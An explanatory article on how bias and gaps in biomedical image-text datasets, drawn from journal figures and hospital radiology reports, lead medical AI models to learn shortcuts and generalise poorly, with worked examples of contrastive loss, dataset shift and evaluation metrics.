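# Bias and gaps in biomedical image-text datasets, and why medical AI models fail to generalise

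## What these datasets are and how their gaps reach a model

A biomedical image-text dataset is a collection of medical images, each paired with a text that describes it. Researchers use these datasets to train AI models that sort scans by disease, search for similar past cases, draft radiology reports or answer doctors' questions about an image. The datasets are cheaper to build than older ones because journal figures already have captions and hospital scans already have reports, whereas researchers used to pay specialists to label thousands of images by hand. But nobody chose these pairs to represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model. Some diseases, scanners, hospitals and groups of people appear far more often than others, and a model that works well on images like those in its training data can fail on images from elsewhere. The ability to keep working on new data is called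 generalisation.

### Journal figures and hospital scans

The chest X-ray of a woman with a large pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) can end up in a dataset by two routes.

If her doctors publish the case, the X-ray becomes part of a figure in a journal article, perhaps beside a CT scan, with a caption such as "Chest X-ray showing a large pleural effusion on the right." Many such articles are free to download from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical papers. A program can download them in bulk and store every figure with its caption to create an article-derived dataset.

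Her hospital keeps the original scan and the report a radiologist dictated when reading it. If the hospital removes the identifying details and releases the files, they form a report-derived dataset.

For the same X-ray, a caption makes only the point its article needs, while a report goes through the whole film, including what is absent from it. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a real report with four numbered remarks: the outline of the heart is normal; a net-like pattern across the lungs could be an unusual infection or old scarring; there is no effusion and no air around the lung; the lower spine shows wear and the right ribs show old fractures. A caption for that film would probably have described the lungs and left out the ribs.

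Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) encountered this difference in *BiomedCLIP*. They took 980 scans from Providence, a US health provider, and used their model to find the most similar journal figure for each. The matched figures recovered 95% of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) cases. For an enlarged heart, the model did worse than CLIP, a general-purpose model with no medical training. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the captions may not cover every condition the way a clinical report does.

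Both kinds of text also contain information that cannot be seen in the image. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain in *MIMIC-CXR* that radiologists work with a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the scan and any earlier scans. A remark such as "heart size is stable" makes sense only in comparison with the previous scan. Captions have the same problem because an author who knows the biopsy result will often include it.

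Article-derived datasets have grown about three-hundredfold since 2018, partly because their builders loosened the rules on which figures to include. ROCO, the earliest one in wide use, focused on radiology and left out compound figures, which have several panels under one caption (Rückert, Bloch and colleagues, 2024, *ROCOv2*). *MedICaT* (Subramanian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) kept compound figures, which made up 75% of its collection. Zhang and colleagues then took every captioned figure they could extract from 4.4 million articles. *BIOMEDICA* (Lozano, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with 6 million articles, and 57% of its images were plots and charts, while microscopy and clinical imaging together made up 17%. The latest collections have turned back towards filtering. *Open-PMC-18M* (Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues, 2025) cut compound figures into panels but attached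 the whole caption to each one, and *MedPMC* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched panels to their own part of the caption.

Report-derived datasets are smaller and much narrower. The three most used contain only chest X-rays, and each comes from a single hospital or hospital system: Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, Stanford in California, and San Juan hospital in Alicante. The Alicante dataset, *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), has reports in Spanish. Stanford's CheXpert was first released without its reports. It offered 14 labels per study, such as "pleural effusion" or "fracture", which a rule-based program had extracted from the report text and marked as positive, negative or uncertain. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) added the reports, and *CCS* (2026), a paper on report generation, gives its size as 223,462 image-report pairs. Until then, the only large English collection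 of scans with their reports came from one Boston hospital.

| Dataset | Released | Size | Images | Text | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCO | 2018 | 81,825 radiology images, 6,127 others | Single-panel figures, mostly radiology | Caption | Rückert and colleagues |
| MedICaT | 2020 | 217,060 figures | Medical figures, about 72% radiology | Caption, plus article sentences citing the figure for 74% | Subramanian and colleagues |
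| PMC-OA | 2023 | 1.65 million pairs | Medical figures, many cut into panels | Caption, often split to match the panel | Kim and colleagues |
| PMC-15M | 2023 | 15,282,336 pairs | Figures of every kind, charts included | Whole caption | Zhang and colleagues |
| BIOMEDICA | 2025 | 24,076,288 pairs | Figures of every kind, charts included | Whole caption, plus paragraphs citing the figure | Lozano and colleagues |
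| Open-PMC-18M | 2025 | 18 million pairs | Panels: 73% pathology and microscopy, 18% radiology, 8% photographs | Whole caption of the original figure | Baghbanzadeh and colleagues |
| MedPMC | 2026 | 11 million pairs | Medical figures and separated panels | Whole caption, or the part that matches the panel | Kim and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2019 | 377,110 images, 227,835 reports | Chest X-rays, Boston | English reports | Johnson and colleagues |
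| CheXpert | 2019 | 224,316 images | Chest X-rays, Stanford | 14 labels from reports; English reports since 2024 | Irvin and colleagues |
| PadChest | 2019 | More than 160,000 images | Chest X-rays, Alicante | Spanish report excerpts and labels | Bustos and colleagues |

### Contrastive training

Most models in this field learn from the pairs by contrastive training, which pulls matching images and texts together in a shared numerical space and pushes mismatched ones apart. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on internet images and captions, popularised the method. ConVIRT was among the first models to use it on chest X-rays and their reports. According to *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI*, ConVIRT needed only a tenth of the labelled images to match a model pretrained on everyday photographs.

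Training goes through the data in batches. For a batch of N pairs, a network called the image encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A separate text encoder turns each text into an embedding of the same length. The program then computes a similarity s(i, k) between every image i and every text k, usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1. This fills an N-by-N grid in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues write the loss for pair i, the quantity that training tries to make small, in a form equivalent to this:

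loss(i) = − log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ) − log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(k, i)/τ) )

The fraction inside the first logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the correct text for image i, out of all N texts. The fraction inside the second is the probability that it gives to the correct image for text i, out of all N images. The temperature τ controls how sharply the model separates close candidates. The program averages the loss over the batch, adjusts both encoders slightly to lower the average, and moves on to the next batch.

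Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's X-ray has similarity 0.8 with her own report, 0.3 with a report of a broken rib and 0.1 with a report of a normal chest, and that τ is 0.2. The first fraction is then 0.90 and contributes 0.11 to the loss, so little needs to change. If a report of a second patient's effusion replaces the broken-rib report, its similarity with her X-ray might reasonably be 0.75, because it describes the same condition. The fraction then drops to 0.55 and the contribution rises to 0.59, so training pushes her X-ray away from a report that correctly describes it.

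Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used batches of 2,048 pairs. In a batch of that size from CheXpert alone, where 40% of training studies are positive for pleural effusion, each X-ray with an effusion would be compared with roughly 800 other reports that also mention one, and the loss would count them all as wrong answers. So a narrow dataset not only lacks some diseases but also fills the batch with near-duplicates. Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*. Encoders accept only a limited length of text, so developers often have a language model shorten clinical notes first, which can make two similar cases look unrelated. The records most damaged by this step belong disproportionately to minority patients.

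The formula also contains no term for disease. The loss falls whenever the encoders pick up on anything that helps match an image with its text, whether fluid in the chest or the make of the X-ray machine.

### From embeddings to diagnoses and answers

Once the two encoders share a space, they can label images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A developer writes a short description of each class, such as "chest X-ray with pleural effusion" and "chest X-ray with no pleural effusion", and the text encoder embeds both. The image encoder embeds the woman's X-ray, and the description more similar to the image becomes the label. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* describes the same rule for questions with five possible answers, where the developer puts "This is an image of" before each option, multiplies its embedding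 with the image's, and takes the highest score. Using this rule, BiomedCLIP, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on PMC-15M, answered 25.1% of a medical journal's picture quizzes correctly, where guessing would get 20%.

Because the labels come from what the encoders have already learned to match, a model does poorly on material missing from its training pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared several models in this way. PLIP, which was trained on pathology images posted on social media, did much worse than BiomedCLIP at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. It also did poorly on slides of lymph nodes with cancer, which Zhang and colleagues suspect are rare on social media. PubMedCLIP, which was trained on radiology figures, beat the general CLIP on pneumonia but mostly trailed it on pathology.

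A chest X-ray model may still benefit from training on other kinds of images. With a simple classifier on top, BiomedCLIP beat BioViL, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, on the same pneumonia benchmark using a tenth of the labelled images. PMC-15M has no more radiology than MIMIC-CXR, and its pairs are probably noisier. Zhang and colleagues credit the variety of their images. That may be right, but the two models also use different image networks, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the data.

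Developers often then reuse the image encoder in a model that answers questions in words. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the encoder turns the image into features, a small connecting network converts these into the kind of input that a language model takes in place of words, and the language model reads them together with the user's question and writes a reply. In LLaVA-Med, for example, the connector is a single linear layer. Its developers trained LLaVA-Med in two stages, first on about 467,000 examples that tie image features to biomedical concepts, then on about 56,000 examples of following instructions.

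A model built on an encoder inherits its weaknesses. Kim and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA-Med with their own encoder and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 16.9 percentage points on OmniMedVQA, a benchmark whose questions mostly depend on recognising what is in the image. It rose by only 1.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, on the clinical questions of MMMU, which depend more on reasoning about a patient's case. If the encoder gives a small effusion and a clear lung almost the same features, even a language model that reasons well may have no basis for telling them apart, yet its answer will read just as fluently.

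### How a new hospital can differ

BiomedCLIP scores very well on data similar to its training data. Zhang and colleagues held back 725,739 image-text pairs from PubMed Central, and for 77% of them the model put the right match among its top five candidates. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues tested models outside PubMed Central, on microscopy images, eye images and MIMIC-CXR. Their own best model put the right match among its top 200 candidates only about 22% of the time on average, and BiomedCLIP did worse. The drop is a poor measure of lost skill because the two tests are not equally hard. Normal chest reports, for example, read much alike, so the exact one is hard to find. Still, the results show that a high score on familiar data is little assurance of a high score elsewhere.

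The general term for the cause is dataset shift, which means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from a new hospital can differ in several ways at once, and these differences need different remedies.

The images can differ even if the patients are the same. About a third of the images in MIMIC-CXR come from portable machines, which staff use for people too ill to stand and which send the beam through the patient from front to back (an "AP" view). Most of the others are standard views with the patient upright, the frontal one taken from back to front ("PA"). Bustos and colleagues point out that the heart looks larger on an AP film because of the geometry. An effusion (fluid around the lung) settles at the bottom of the chest with a curved upper edge when the patient is standing, but spreads into a haze over the whole side when the patient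 is lying down. The woman's X-ray would therefore look quite different on a day when she could not get out of bed. Scanner settings and image processing add further differences.

Datasets also differ in disease prevalence, the share of patients in a given setting who have the disease. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* compares the training images of MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford. Lung opacity, a white area where the lung should be dark, appears in 22.4% of the Boston images and 49.4% of the Stanford ones. Images with no finding make up 33.3% of the Boston set and 8.9% of the Stanford set. Some of this gap may come from how radiologists at each hospital word their reports, because software extracted the labels from the text. Even so, a model that has learned Stanford's rates will overestimate how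 often Boston patients have abnormalities.

The disease itself can look different, because it is at a different stage or takes a different form. Kim and colleagues warn that journals may favour clear images, unusual cases and findings that are easy to see. A published effusion is therefore likely to be large. A clinic that X-rays everyone with a cough will also find thin layers of fluid that barely blunt the corner of the lung, and a model that learned the word "effusion" from journal figures may have been trained on very few of those.

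Lastly, two hospitals can have the same overall disease rate but different rates within groups of patients. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are over 65 and 20% of patients at each have an effusion. At the first hospital the rate is 30% among older patients and 10% among younger ones, and at the second it is 20% in both groups. A model trained at the first hospital that uses signs of age to adjust its predictions will raise too many alarms for older patients at the second and miss too many effusions among younger ones. Comparing overall prevalence would not reveal the problem. Models do have access to this kind of demographic information. Mehda and colleagues report that the embeddings of CheXzero, a contrastive chest X-ray model, let a program predict race and sex far better than human readers can, even after researchers removed words for race and sex from the text.

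Testing a model on held-out patients from the original hospital will not reveal any of these problems, because those patients come from the same population, with the same disease rates, and were imaged on the same machines.

### Shortcuts, and one skew followed to a wrong diagnosis

Many of these differences lead to errors through shortcuts, which are features that are correlated with the disease in the training data but are not signs of it. Bustos and colleagues list tubes and catheters, image quality, and patient position among the common shortcuts in chest X-rays.

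In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, 400 are portable films of very sick patients, 240 of whom have an effusion. The other 600 are standing films, with an effusion in 60. A model could ignore the lungs, predict "effusion" for every portable film and "no effusion" for every standing one, and be right 780 times out of 1,000.

Contrastive training encourages an encoder to associate disease with portable films and tubes. Reports in MIMIC-CXR can include a section on technique, so recognising a portable film helps to match an image with its text. Sick patients also have more tubes, which radiologists mention, and 56% of training studies in CheXpert carry the label for a support device. An encoder that clearly represents these features will have a lower loss than one that does not. Because effusions are common in the same reports, the embedding for "pleural effusion"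 ends up close to the embedding for "portable".

If the woman goes to a walk-in clinic with a cough, and every patient there stands for the X-ray, the model may miss the fluid at the base of her right lung. The fluid raises her score, but the standing view lowers it below the cut-off, so the model reports no effusion. Unless a radiologist looks at the film, she goes home undiagnosed. On a ward that uses the portable machine for every patient, the same shortcut causes false alarms. If one patient in ten there has an effusion, a model that relied only on the view would flag everyone, and nine out of ten alarms would be false.

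A real model uses genuine signs as well as the shortcut, so the damage is less complete than this but harder to notice. Bustos and colleagues illustrate a related risk with the heart. If a dataset has few AP views, a model may not learn that hearts look bigger in them, and it will then wrongly predict an enlarged heart in a healthy patient. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Measuring the errors

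A few standard measures of such mistakes can be calculated from one small table. Suppose a model estimates the probability of an effusion for each of 100 patients, 20 of whom have one. The developers set the model to flag any patient with a probability of 50% or above.

| Predicted probability | With effusion | Without effusion | Share who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 70% | 6 | 6 | 50% |
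| 12% | 3 | 22 | 12% |
| 2% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The top two rows show the patients the model flags. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of sick patients it classifies as healthy, 4 of 20, or 20%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy, 72 of 80, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, 8 of 80, or 10%.

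All four numbers depend on the cut-off. Lowering it to 10% makes the model flag the third row too, which raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 62.5%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 possible pairs of a sick patient and a healthy one. The sick patient scores higher in the equivalent of 1,448 of them, which gives an AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

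Calibration, which AUC does not measure, is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. They match in the lower two rows, but the model is overconfident in the upper two, where only half of the patients it put at 70% have an effusion. Halving every probability in the table would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but the top row would fall to 47.5% and no patient would reach the 50% cut-off.

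A model can therefore have a high AUC and still give bad probabilities. The AUC also describes performance only on the patients tested. Irvin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.93 or slightly higher for pleural effusion with most of their training methods, on 200 studies labelled by three radiologists, but those studies came from Stanford, like the training data. Finding out whether the same model would do as well in Boston or Alicante requires an external test, on patients from a hospital or source that contributed nothing to training.

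## Checking figures and captions taken from journal articles

Authors choose figures to support an argument, and they write captions for readers who have the rest of the article. Dataset builders who turn this material into training pairs must discard most of it and decide which words belong to which picture. Kim and colleagues, who released MedPMC in July 2026, published counts and test scores for every stage of this work, so readers can see where pairs are lost and where errors arise.

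Suppose the woman with the pleural effusion turns out to have tuberculosis, and her doctors publish the case. Their figure has four panels: (a) her chest X-ray, (b) a CT scan taken after they drained the fluid, (c) a biopsy slide and (d) a chart of the fluid drained each day. The caption is "(a) Large right pleural effusion. (b) CT after drainage. (c) Biopsy confirming tuberculosis. (d) Daily drainage volume."

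### From 6.1 million articles to 11 million pairs

MedPMC's pipeline has five stages, after a first check of licences.

| Step | What remains | What the step loses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check | 5.1 million of 6.1 million articles | 600,000 articles whose licences forbid adapted copies; 407,000 with no standard licence code |
| 1. Screen figures by their text | 3.7 million figures | About 7% of medical figures, going by the test set |
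| 2. Find compound figures | 3.1 million compound, 0.6 million single | A few figures of each kind, taken for the other |
| 3. Cut compound figures into panels | 29 million panels | Boxes that cut through a panel or cover two |
| 4. Match the caption to the panels | 12.5 million pairs | 16.5 million panels; swapped captions can remain |
| 5. Drop non-medical panels | 7.3 million pairs | 5.2 million panels, among them a few medical ones |

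About a million of the articles that passed the licence check have non-commercial licences, so a company would have to leave those out as well.

In the first stage, a classifier reads the caption and the article's sentences about the figure, then decides whether the picture is likely to be medical. This avoids downloading millions of unneeded images. The classifier found 93.1% of the medical figures in a test set labelled by people. Its F1 score, which combines that percentage with the share of chosen figures that really are medical, was 93.2 out of 100, compared with 61.7 for the keyword search behind MedICaT. Because the classifier never sees the picture, the figures it misses are probably those with vague text, such as a scan captioned "Findings at admission".

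In the next two stages, one program identifies the compound figures, which made up 84% of what was left, and another draws a box around each panel. To build Open-PMC-18M, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained a panel detector on 500,000 compound figures that a program had assembled from single images. It scored 98.6 out of 100 on new figures from the same program but only 36.9 on a benchmark of real published figures. Kim and colleagues trained their detector on real figures and report a score of 89.8, though the two teams may have calculated their scores differently.

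The fourth stage loses the most data. A small image-text model receives the whole figure, the separate panels and the full caption, and writes one sub-caption per panel. Kim and colleagues then discarded every figure where the number of sub-captions differed from the number of panels, which removed 57% of all panels. The discarded figures usually had many panels or unclear boundaries between them, so this stage probably affects large microscopy grids and series of scans that follow one patient over time the most.

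This check catches a missing sub-caption but not a swap. If the model gave the woman's X-ray the words "CT after drainage" and her CT the words "Large right pleural effusion", there would still be four sub-captions for four panels, and both wrong pairs would enter the dataset. On 455 human-annotated figures, the model's sub-captions scored 81.4 out of 100 for overlap with the human ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 75.2 without special training, and the older method behind PMC-OA, which splits captions by rules and then matches them with a CLIP model, scored 48.5. Matching has improved a great deal but is still the least reliable step, and the score does not measure the share of wrong pairs that pass the count check.

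The last stage removes the woman's drainage chart, but the chart still ends up in the dataset because MedPMC also keeps all 3.1 million compound figures uncut, each with its full caption. These make up 28% of the final 11 million pairs. The rest are 7.3 million panels and 0.6 million single figures.

### Charts, diagrams and the meaning of "medical"

Five annotators, three of them with medical training, judged 4.7% of a sample of 2,906 MedPMC images to be non-medical, compared with 80.3% of 432 images from BIOMEDICA. Charts and graphs alone made up 42% of the BIOMEDICA sample.

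That 80.3% is easy to misread because Kim and colleagues sampled only single-panel figures, while 61% of BIOMEDICA's figures are compound, and a lot of medical material appears in compound figures. Microscopy outside pathology made up 32% of the MedPMC sample, which is mostly panels cut from compound figures, but only one of the 432 BIOMEDICA images. The small sample size matters little, since it leaves a margin of about four points either way. BIOMEDICA is also meant to cover biology as a whole, so chemical structures and images from animal experiments belong in it, but Kim and colleagues count both as non-medical.

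MedPMC also defines "medical" broadly. Pathology slides make up about 25% of its images, X-rays 4% and mammograms 0.2%. At these proportions, its 7.9 million single images include roughly 300,000 X-rays of all body parts, fewer than the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR alone. The manual check's random sample of 2,906 images contains about five mammograms, so a low overall error rate is no evidence that the mammograms are clean. A team that needs one kind of image should check a separate sample of that kind.

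Charts are less clearly useless. In *BioLoom*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 52.4 million pairs (13.1 million whole figures and 39.3 million panels) from the figures in BIOMEDICA. They removed figures made up entirely of charts but kept any chart that shared a figure with a biomedical image. They compared several recipes at 25 million pairs each, and this one gave a zero-shot accuracy of 49.4%, averaged over ten fields of biology and medicine. Accuracy fell to 44.6% when they put chart-only figures back in place of some of the other pairs, and to 47.6% when they removed every chart. So chart-only figures did harm, while charts beside images may have helped a little, perhaps because the chart's caption describes the same experiment in other words. On this evidence, the woman's drainage chart is worth keeping as long as it stays with her scans.

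The proportions may matter less for models that write text. In *Beyond Captions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that after filtering BIOMEDICA for text quality and medical relevance, plots and charts still took up 51.2% of the training tokens (the small pieces into which a model breaks text and images) and clinical images only 7.5%. They then tried several mixtures on a language model that also takes images. Its average score on five medical benchmarks rose from 62.4 to 63.3 when the share of biomedical images, including microscopy and laboratory pictures, increased from 28% to 45%. The score was 62.5 at 70% and 62.7 at 100%. These differences of less than one point are too small to identify a best mixture.

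### Changing only the training data

Kim and colleagues ran the best-controlled test so far of whether this cleaning produces a better model. They retrained BMC-CLIP, a contrastive model from BIOMEDICA's builders, with the same network, starting weights and settings, and changed only the data. The new model, MedPMC-CLIP, was trained on fewer than half as many image-text pairs, but its zero-shot AUC across 26 public benchmarks was on average 7.1 points higher on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 8.0). It did better in 10 of 11 specialties.

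This is good evidence that the content of a dataset can matter more than its size. However, it doesn't separate the effect of removing charts from the effects of cutting panels or matching captions, because all three changed together. The benchmarks also don't closely reflect hospital practice. Nine of the 26 are cell-biology tasks, including sorting pollen grains. Two use chest X-rays, and one uses 156 breast ultrasound images.

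Yang and colleagues later compared MedPMC-CLIP, on a wider set of 67 tasks, with a BIOMEDICA model whose training data already left out charts and tables. MedPMC-CLIP scored 48.8% overall and the BIOMEDICA model scored 43.6%, but almost all of that difference came from two of the ten fields.

| Field | BIOMEDICA model | MedPMC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Cytology (single cells) | 9.0% | 38.2% |
| Microbes and parasites | 32.3% | 50.1% |
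| Histopathology (tissue slides) | 51.3% | 59.5% |
| Ophthalmology | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| Dermatology | 43.8% | 45.5% |
| Radiology | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Surgery and anatomy | 41.4% | 35.1% |

Cytology and microbes accounted for 90% of the difference in the overall average. The BIOMEDICA model's cytology score was below the 13.8% expected from guessing. MedPMC-CLIP was behind in radiology, where OpenCLIP, a general model trained on ordinary web images, had the highest score of any model compared, 64.9%. Zero-shot accuracy can shift with the wording of the class descriptions, so a gap of a few points in one field is weak evidence. Even so, a team that wants to read chest X-rays has no reason yet to assume that a cleaner set of journal figures will be the best starting point.

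Kim and colleagues found similarly uneven gains in LLaVA-Med's question answering. The 1.9-point gain on MMMU's clinical questions was measured on only 314 questions, and its interval ran from −4.1 to 8.0. On OmniMedVQA, accuracy improved most at naming the type of image, from 46.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy at diagnosing disease and grading lesions rose from 34.2% to 45.4% but remained below half.

### Captions that go beyond the picture

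Cleaner images do not help if the text describes something the image cannot show. If the woman's doctors had published her X-ray on its own, they might well have written "Chest X-ray of a patient with tuberculous pleural effusion." The fluid is visible, but an effusion from heart failure or cancer can look the same on the film. Contrastive training rewards the encoder for using any feature of the image that correlates with the word "tuberculous". If nothing in the lungs indicates tuberculosis, that feature could be the age of the film or the patient's build. Kim and colleagues list captions that describe what the image cannot show among the faults of their source material, along with incomplete descriptions and inconsistent terms.

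Captions also leave out much that is visible in the figure. *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a medical model for 2D and 3D scans, describes captions from papers as "sparse supervision".

More text is lost during training. *No Tokens Wasted* (Sun, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that most text encoders of this kind read only the first 77 tokens, a limit that discarded 55% of the text in a set of 6 million BIOMEDICA captions. Raising the limit to 512 tokens reduced the loss to 2.2%. Authors usually describe panels in order, so the last panels in a long caption are most likely to lose their description.

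Reading more text helped the models mainly on material from journals. Sun and colleagues had their models match 1,000 long captions from recent articles to their figures. The model that read 77 tokens ranked the right figure first for 37.2% of captions, and the one that read 512 tokens did so for 68.9%. But on 1,000 chest X-rays and their reports from MIMIC-CXR, the right X-ray was among the top ten for about 10% of reports, whichever model they used.

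Published images also carry marks that a new hospital scan lacks, such as arrows pointing to the finding, panel letters, measurements, and sometimes the name of a structure or disease. An arrow at the base of the woman's right lung makes her X-ray easier to match with a caption about an effusion, and an encoder can lower its loss by detecting the arrow rather than the fluid. MedPMC's five stages include no step that removes such marks, and cutting up a compound figure can leave the panel letter in the corner of the crop. None of the tests above compares the same images with and without their arrows and lettering. A team could do this with little effort by painting over the marks in a few hundred images and counting how often the model's answer changes.

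### Splitting panels, trimming captions and adding context

Builders have tried three ways to bring image and text closer together.

Splitting a figure into panels does little if each panel keeps the caption of the whole figure. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained one model on 6 million whole figures and another on 18 million panels cut and filtered from the same collection. The first model ranked the right match among its top 200 candidates in 21.2% of searches, and the second in only slightly more, 21.6%. For eye images, the share rose by more than two points, both when the model searched for text and when it searched for images. For MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 25.0% to 22.6% when the model searched for the report and from 25.7% to 23.9% when it searched for the X-ray. Classification results were also mixed. The F1 score for pneumonia on chest X-rays rose from 68.8 to 86.2, but scores fell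 on all three tasks that involved naming organs on CT scans.

The woman's figure suggests why. After the figure is split into panels, her X-ray still comes with a caption that also describes a CT scan, a biopsy and a drainage chart. If two of her panels land in the same training batch, the formula treats the second panel's identical copy of the caption as a wrong match for the first panel.

Yang and colleagues changed the loss to deal with this second problem. Text from other articles still counts as a wrong answer for an image, but the main part of the loss now ignores text from the same article. A second part, with one-twentieth of the weight, treats text from the other panels of the same figure as a partial match. In a direct comparison with the standard loss, the new loss raised zero-shot accuracy from 51.6% to 52.9%. On their own benchmark of 15,000 figures, it raised the share of searches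 that ranked the right match first from 49.7% to 57.1%.

They also compared training on panels, whole figures, and both. Accuracy was 40.2% with panels alone, 32.5% with whole figures alone, and 49.4% with both. The panels seem to supply detail and the whole figures context. But the result for whole figures may be too low, because the dataset has only 13.1 million of them, so a run of 25 million pairs would have had to repeat some.

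The second remedy, trimming, removes caption details that the image cannot show. Sun and colleagues used it to build BIOMEDICA-LongCAP, a set of 1 million pairs. A model that handles both images and text first expands the original caption with the abstract and the sentences that mention the figure. It then splits the result into single features and marks each one as visible or not visible in the image. It rewrites the caption with only the visible features and spells out the abbreviations. For the woman's X-ray, the new caption should keep "large right pleural effusion" and drop "tuberculosis". However, a diagnosis printed on the film counts as visible under the rules, so it stays.

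The results do not yet show that trimming works. Sun and colleagues first trained a model on ordinary captions with 8,192 pairs per batch, and its zero-shot accuracy was 50.2%. When they doubled the batch size, accuracy dropped to 40.8%. Adding the rewritten captions at the larger batch size brought it back to 49.5%. Compared with the first model, the one with rewritten captions did better in pathology (47.7% against 42.9%) and radiology (67.0% against 63.2%) but much worse in microscopy (37.3% against 53.4%). The rewritten captions are also longer, averaging 323 tokens rather than 127, and were added to the original 6 million pairs, so any improvement may come from the extra text or data rather than from the trimming.

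The third remedy instead adds context from the article. For each panel, Yang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite write two short texts. One describes only what is visible, and the other also uses the caption and up to two paragraphs that mention the figure. They trained on either text or both, again with 25 million pairs.

| Text paired with each panel | Zero-shot accuracy | Right match ranked first, own benchmark | Right match ranked first, BioMedFlickr |
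|---|---|---|---|
| Visible content only | 49.3% | 41.1% | 5.8% |
| With article context | 49.4% | 43.8% | 6.1% |
| Both | 49.4% | 47.7% | 6.1% |

Accuracy at naming what is in an image hardly changed. Matching figures with short captions improved on the study's own benchmark, but the gain almost vanished on BioMedFlickr, an existing set of 7,185 captioned images. No version of the experiment paired the panels with their original captions, so it does not show whether rewriting the captions was worthwhile.

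Context from the wrong part of an article can also lower a model's score. Zhu and colleagues trained a multimodal language model on a billion tokens of BIOMEDICA, in several versions. With captions only, it averaged 62.9 on the five medical benchmarks. Adding the article's text around the figures lowered the score to 61.8. They recovered about half a point by keeping each paragraph only with the figures it cites, removing repeated paragraphs, and no longer running together passages from distant parts of the article. Filtering out garbled text added almost nothing, and a mixture with 45% biomedical images brought the score to 63.3.

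Zhu and colleagues ran two further controls to measure what the context contributed. With the same mixture of images, captions alone scored 0.8 points lower than captions with the repaired context. Replacing each passage with a random stretch of the same article lowered the score by 1.75 points, so the link between figure and passage matters, not just the extra medical text. The effects are small but go in the same direction on all five benchmarks. Training on all 13.65 billion tokens of raw BIOMEDICA captions gave an average score of 62.35, compared with 62.37 without this training.

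### When a model writes the caption

Trimming a caption or adding context to it relies on a model to write the new text. The original may be clumsy, but its writer knew the patient, whereas the model can make things up. It might report fluid on both sides of the chest when only the right side has any, or add "no sign of infection" because such phrases often follow a description of fluid.

Zhu and colleagues considered filtering out bad image-text pairs by using a model to score how well each text fits its image. When they audited the scores, they found that the model sometimes gave unsupported reasons for marking a pair down and sometimes missed an explicit mismatch. They dropped the idea and judged the pairs by their text alone.

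The rewriting in BIOMEDICA-LongCAP depends on much the same ability. Sun and colleagues used a single model, Qwen2-VL, to write the expanded captions and to decide which features are visible, and they report no human check of those decisions. If the model wrongly identifies a feature as visible, no later step corrects the error. Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by requiring two models to agree, and produced 610,000 detailed captions this way from journal articles and case reports. Agreement should remove errors that only one model makes, but it helps less with errors that both make, and models trained on similar data are likely to share some.

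Another weakness of the Gemini captions is that the model receives the original caption along with the image, even when it is meant to describe only what is visible. Given "Biopsy confirming tuberculosis", it may describe scarring at the top of the lungs that it would not have reported from the film alone. If so, the diagnosis would enter the training data as visual findings, and a reader could not tell that it came from the biopsy.

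The model in MedPMC's fourth stage is less risky because it divides up an existing caption instead of describing the image. About 20,600 of its training examples came from GPT-4 and fewer than 2,000 from people, but Kim and colleagues tested it on figures that people had annotated.

Benchmark scores are a poor way to find caption errors. If the same model wrote both the training and test captions, a model that has learned its mistakes will score well. It is more useful to have a radiologist read a random sample of the kind of image-caption pairs the project needs and mark each statement in the captions as visible, not visible or wrong. If a sample of 300 pairs contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

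### Which cases reach a journal

Some faults arise before any program processes the article, partly because journals prefer rare and striking cases. Kim and colleagues add that published images may also differ from routine ones in how and where they were taken, their quality and the patients they show. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues warn that their data may reflect the practices of particular institutions and journals, so models could generalise poorly to under-represented patients and other clinical settings.

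Publication choices also affect the text. A radiologist's report on a healthy chest states that there is no effusion, but journal articles seldom include normal films, and usually only for comparison. A model trained on captions therefore learns from many descriptions of disease and few of its absence. In zero-shot classification, where it must choose between a description with the disease and one without, it may be biased towards finding disease. Filtering cannot fix this, because the articles never included the missing films.

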